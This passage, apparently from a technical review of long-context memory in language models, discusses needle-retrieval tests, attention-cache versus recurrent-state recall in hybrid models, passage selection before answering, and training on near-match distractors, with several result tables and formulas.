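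Needle tests show the effect of this limit. In *Forgetting Transformer* (2025), a softmax model that learns to discount older tokens retrieved needles almost perfectly within its training length, while DeltaNet and Mamba-2 did poorly. *Log-Linear Attention* (2025) let the memory grow slowly with the input. On tests with several needles, this change improved Mamba-2 on eight of nine measures and Gated DeltaNet on all nine.

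Hybrid models contain both kinds of memory, so researchers can test each one separately. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) ran each model on a text, then kept only its attention cache, which stores the keys and values, or only its recurrent state. Qwen3.5-4B found 89% of the values in a small dictionary with only the attention cache, and none with only the recurrent state.

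In a test of false recall, models read lists such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and had to say whether "sleep" had appeared. The table shows how often they said yes to words that were not in the list.

| Model | Recurrent state only, associated word | Recurrent state only, unrelated word | Attention cache only, associated word | Attention cache only, unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
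| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 1% | 29% | 20% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 18% | 60% | 56% |

In Qwen3.5-4B, the recurrent state seems to preserve the list's general meaning without its exact words, while the attention cache leads the model to reject the associated word. The contrast is weaker in some other models. With the attention cache, Falcon-H1-7B accepted associated and unrelated words at similar rates, which suggests a general tendency to answer yes. Qwen3.5-27B accepted associated words equally often with either memory.

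None of these models made such errors with both memories intact. Removing one memory puts a model in a state it never encountered in training, so some of the errors may come from the intervention. For dictionary lookup, Afendulev and colleagues reduced this concern by combining the attention cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. The answer almost always contained the value from the text that supplied the attention cache. They did not use this swap for the false-recall lists.

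### Selecting passages before answering

Fewer candidates mean fewer chances for a distractor to score high, but a filter may also discard the evidence. Ghaffari and colleagues express this trade-off by changing their earlier bound. If a filter keeps K distractors and misses the evidence with probability η, then

accuracy ≤ η + a₀ + (1 − a₀) · Φ(b/σ)^K

A smaller K lowers the risk from distractors, while a larger η means the model more often has to answer without the evidence. η loosens the bound because the formula treats every missed case as one the model might still answer correctly, not because missing the evidence improves accuracy.

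One experiment tested the trade-off between giving a model the full input and giving it only selected passages. GPT-4.1 answered 100 questions, each requiring two passages hidden among others in inputs of 4,000 to 512,000 tokens. The model received either the full input or a limited number of passages selected by keyword search. The prompts were otherwise the same.

| Input length | Passages selected | Both needed passages kept | Accuracy with full input | Accuracy with selection |
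|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 16 of about 29 | 94% | 66% | 64% |
| 32,000 | 16 of about 232 | 92% | 65% | 65% |
| 128,000 | 16 of about 930 | 86% | 59% | 64% |
| 512,000 | 16 of about 3,711 | 79% | 57% | 59% |
| 512,000 | 192 of about 3,711 | 93% | 57% | 64% |

The full input caused no clear harm up to 32,000 tokens, so selection had little to improve. At 512,000 tokens, the search kept both needed passages for 79 of the 100 questions, and selection raised accuracy on those 79 from 59.5% to 70.9%, or nine more correct answers. Most of this gain was lost across all 100 questions because the search missed evidence for the other 21.

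Keeping 192 passages reduced the misses and raised the overall gain to 7 percentage points. The 95% interval for that gain runs from 0 to 14 points, so the net benefit is still uncertain. Even this larger selection had only about 25,000 tokens, a twentieth of the full input.

Each question came with eight distractor passages from the original dataset, so the test included near-matches. But a keyword search probably keeps many near-matches and removes mostly unrelated text. The results are therefore stronger evidence that selection helps with long inputs than that it helps with near-matches. Averaging over groups of similar passages can also reduce competition, but it can make the target harder to find if the groups are wrong.

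### Training on near-matches

Training can teach a model to give similar items different keys, which helps with competing items that filters don't remove. Easy examples are not enough, as Mohsenvand's class offsets show. Sets of 16 items almost never contain priorities close enough for a small scoring error to change the answer, so training on them does little to remove the error.

Gollapudi and colleagues trained their document-finding model on one right document and 15 near-matches that did not answer the query, using a language model to filter out any that did. Given 500 documents, the model found the right one for 95.8% of MS MARCO queries, about the same as the conventional search model. But every version they compared was trained with near-matches, so the comparison does not show how much those examples contributed.

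Mohsenvand provides a direct comparison on a different problem, finding groups of mutually reachable points in a graph. Mohsenvand ran several saved models on small graphs that differed by a single connection and added the graphs on which the models disagreed to the training set. Accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.1%. This supports training on examples that differ in one decisive detail, but the task is not a lookup among similar keys. The small transformer that learned to ignore grammatical attractors performed a task closer to such a lookup, though its sentences came from fixed templates.

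Ghaffari and colleagues propose training attention scores directly, but they have not tested the idea. Their loss adds two penalties to the usual one for a wrong answer:

loss = answer loss − λ · ln α + μ · Σ max(0, sᵢ − s + mᵢ)

Here α is the target's attention weight, s is its score, sᵢ is a distractor's score, and mᵢ is the margin by which s should exceed sᵢ. The constants λ and μ set the strength of the penalties. The first penalty grows as α falls, and the second applies to each distractor whose score comes within mᵢ of s. Distractors that more closely resemble the target need a larger mᵢ.

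Both penalties are useful because a margin large enough for one distractor may be too small for many. The loss requires someone to label the target and distractors in each training example, which is easy for artificial lists but much harder for ordinary documents.
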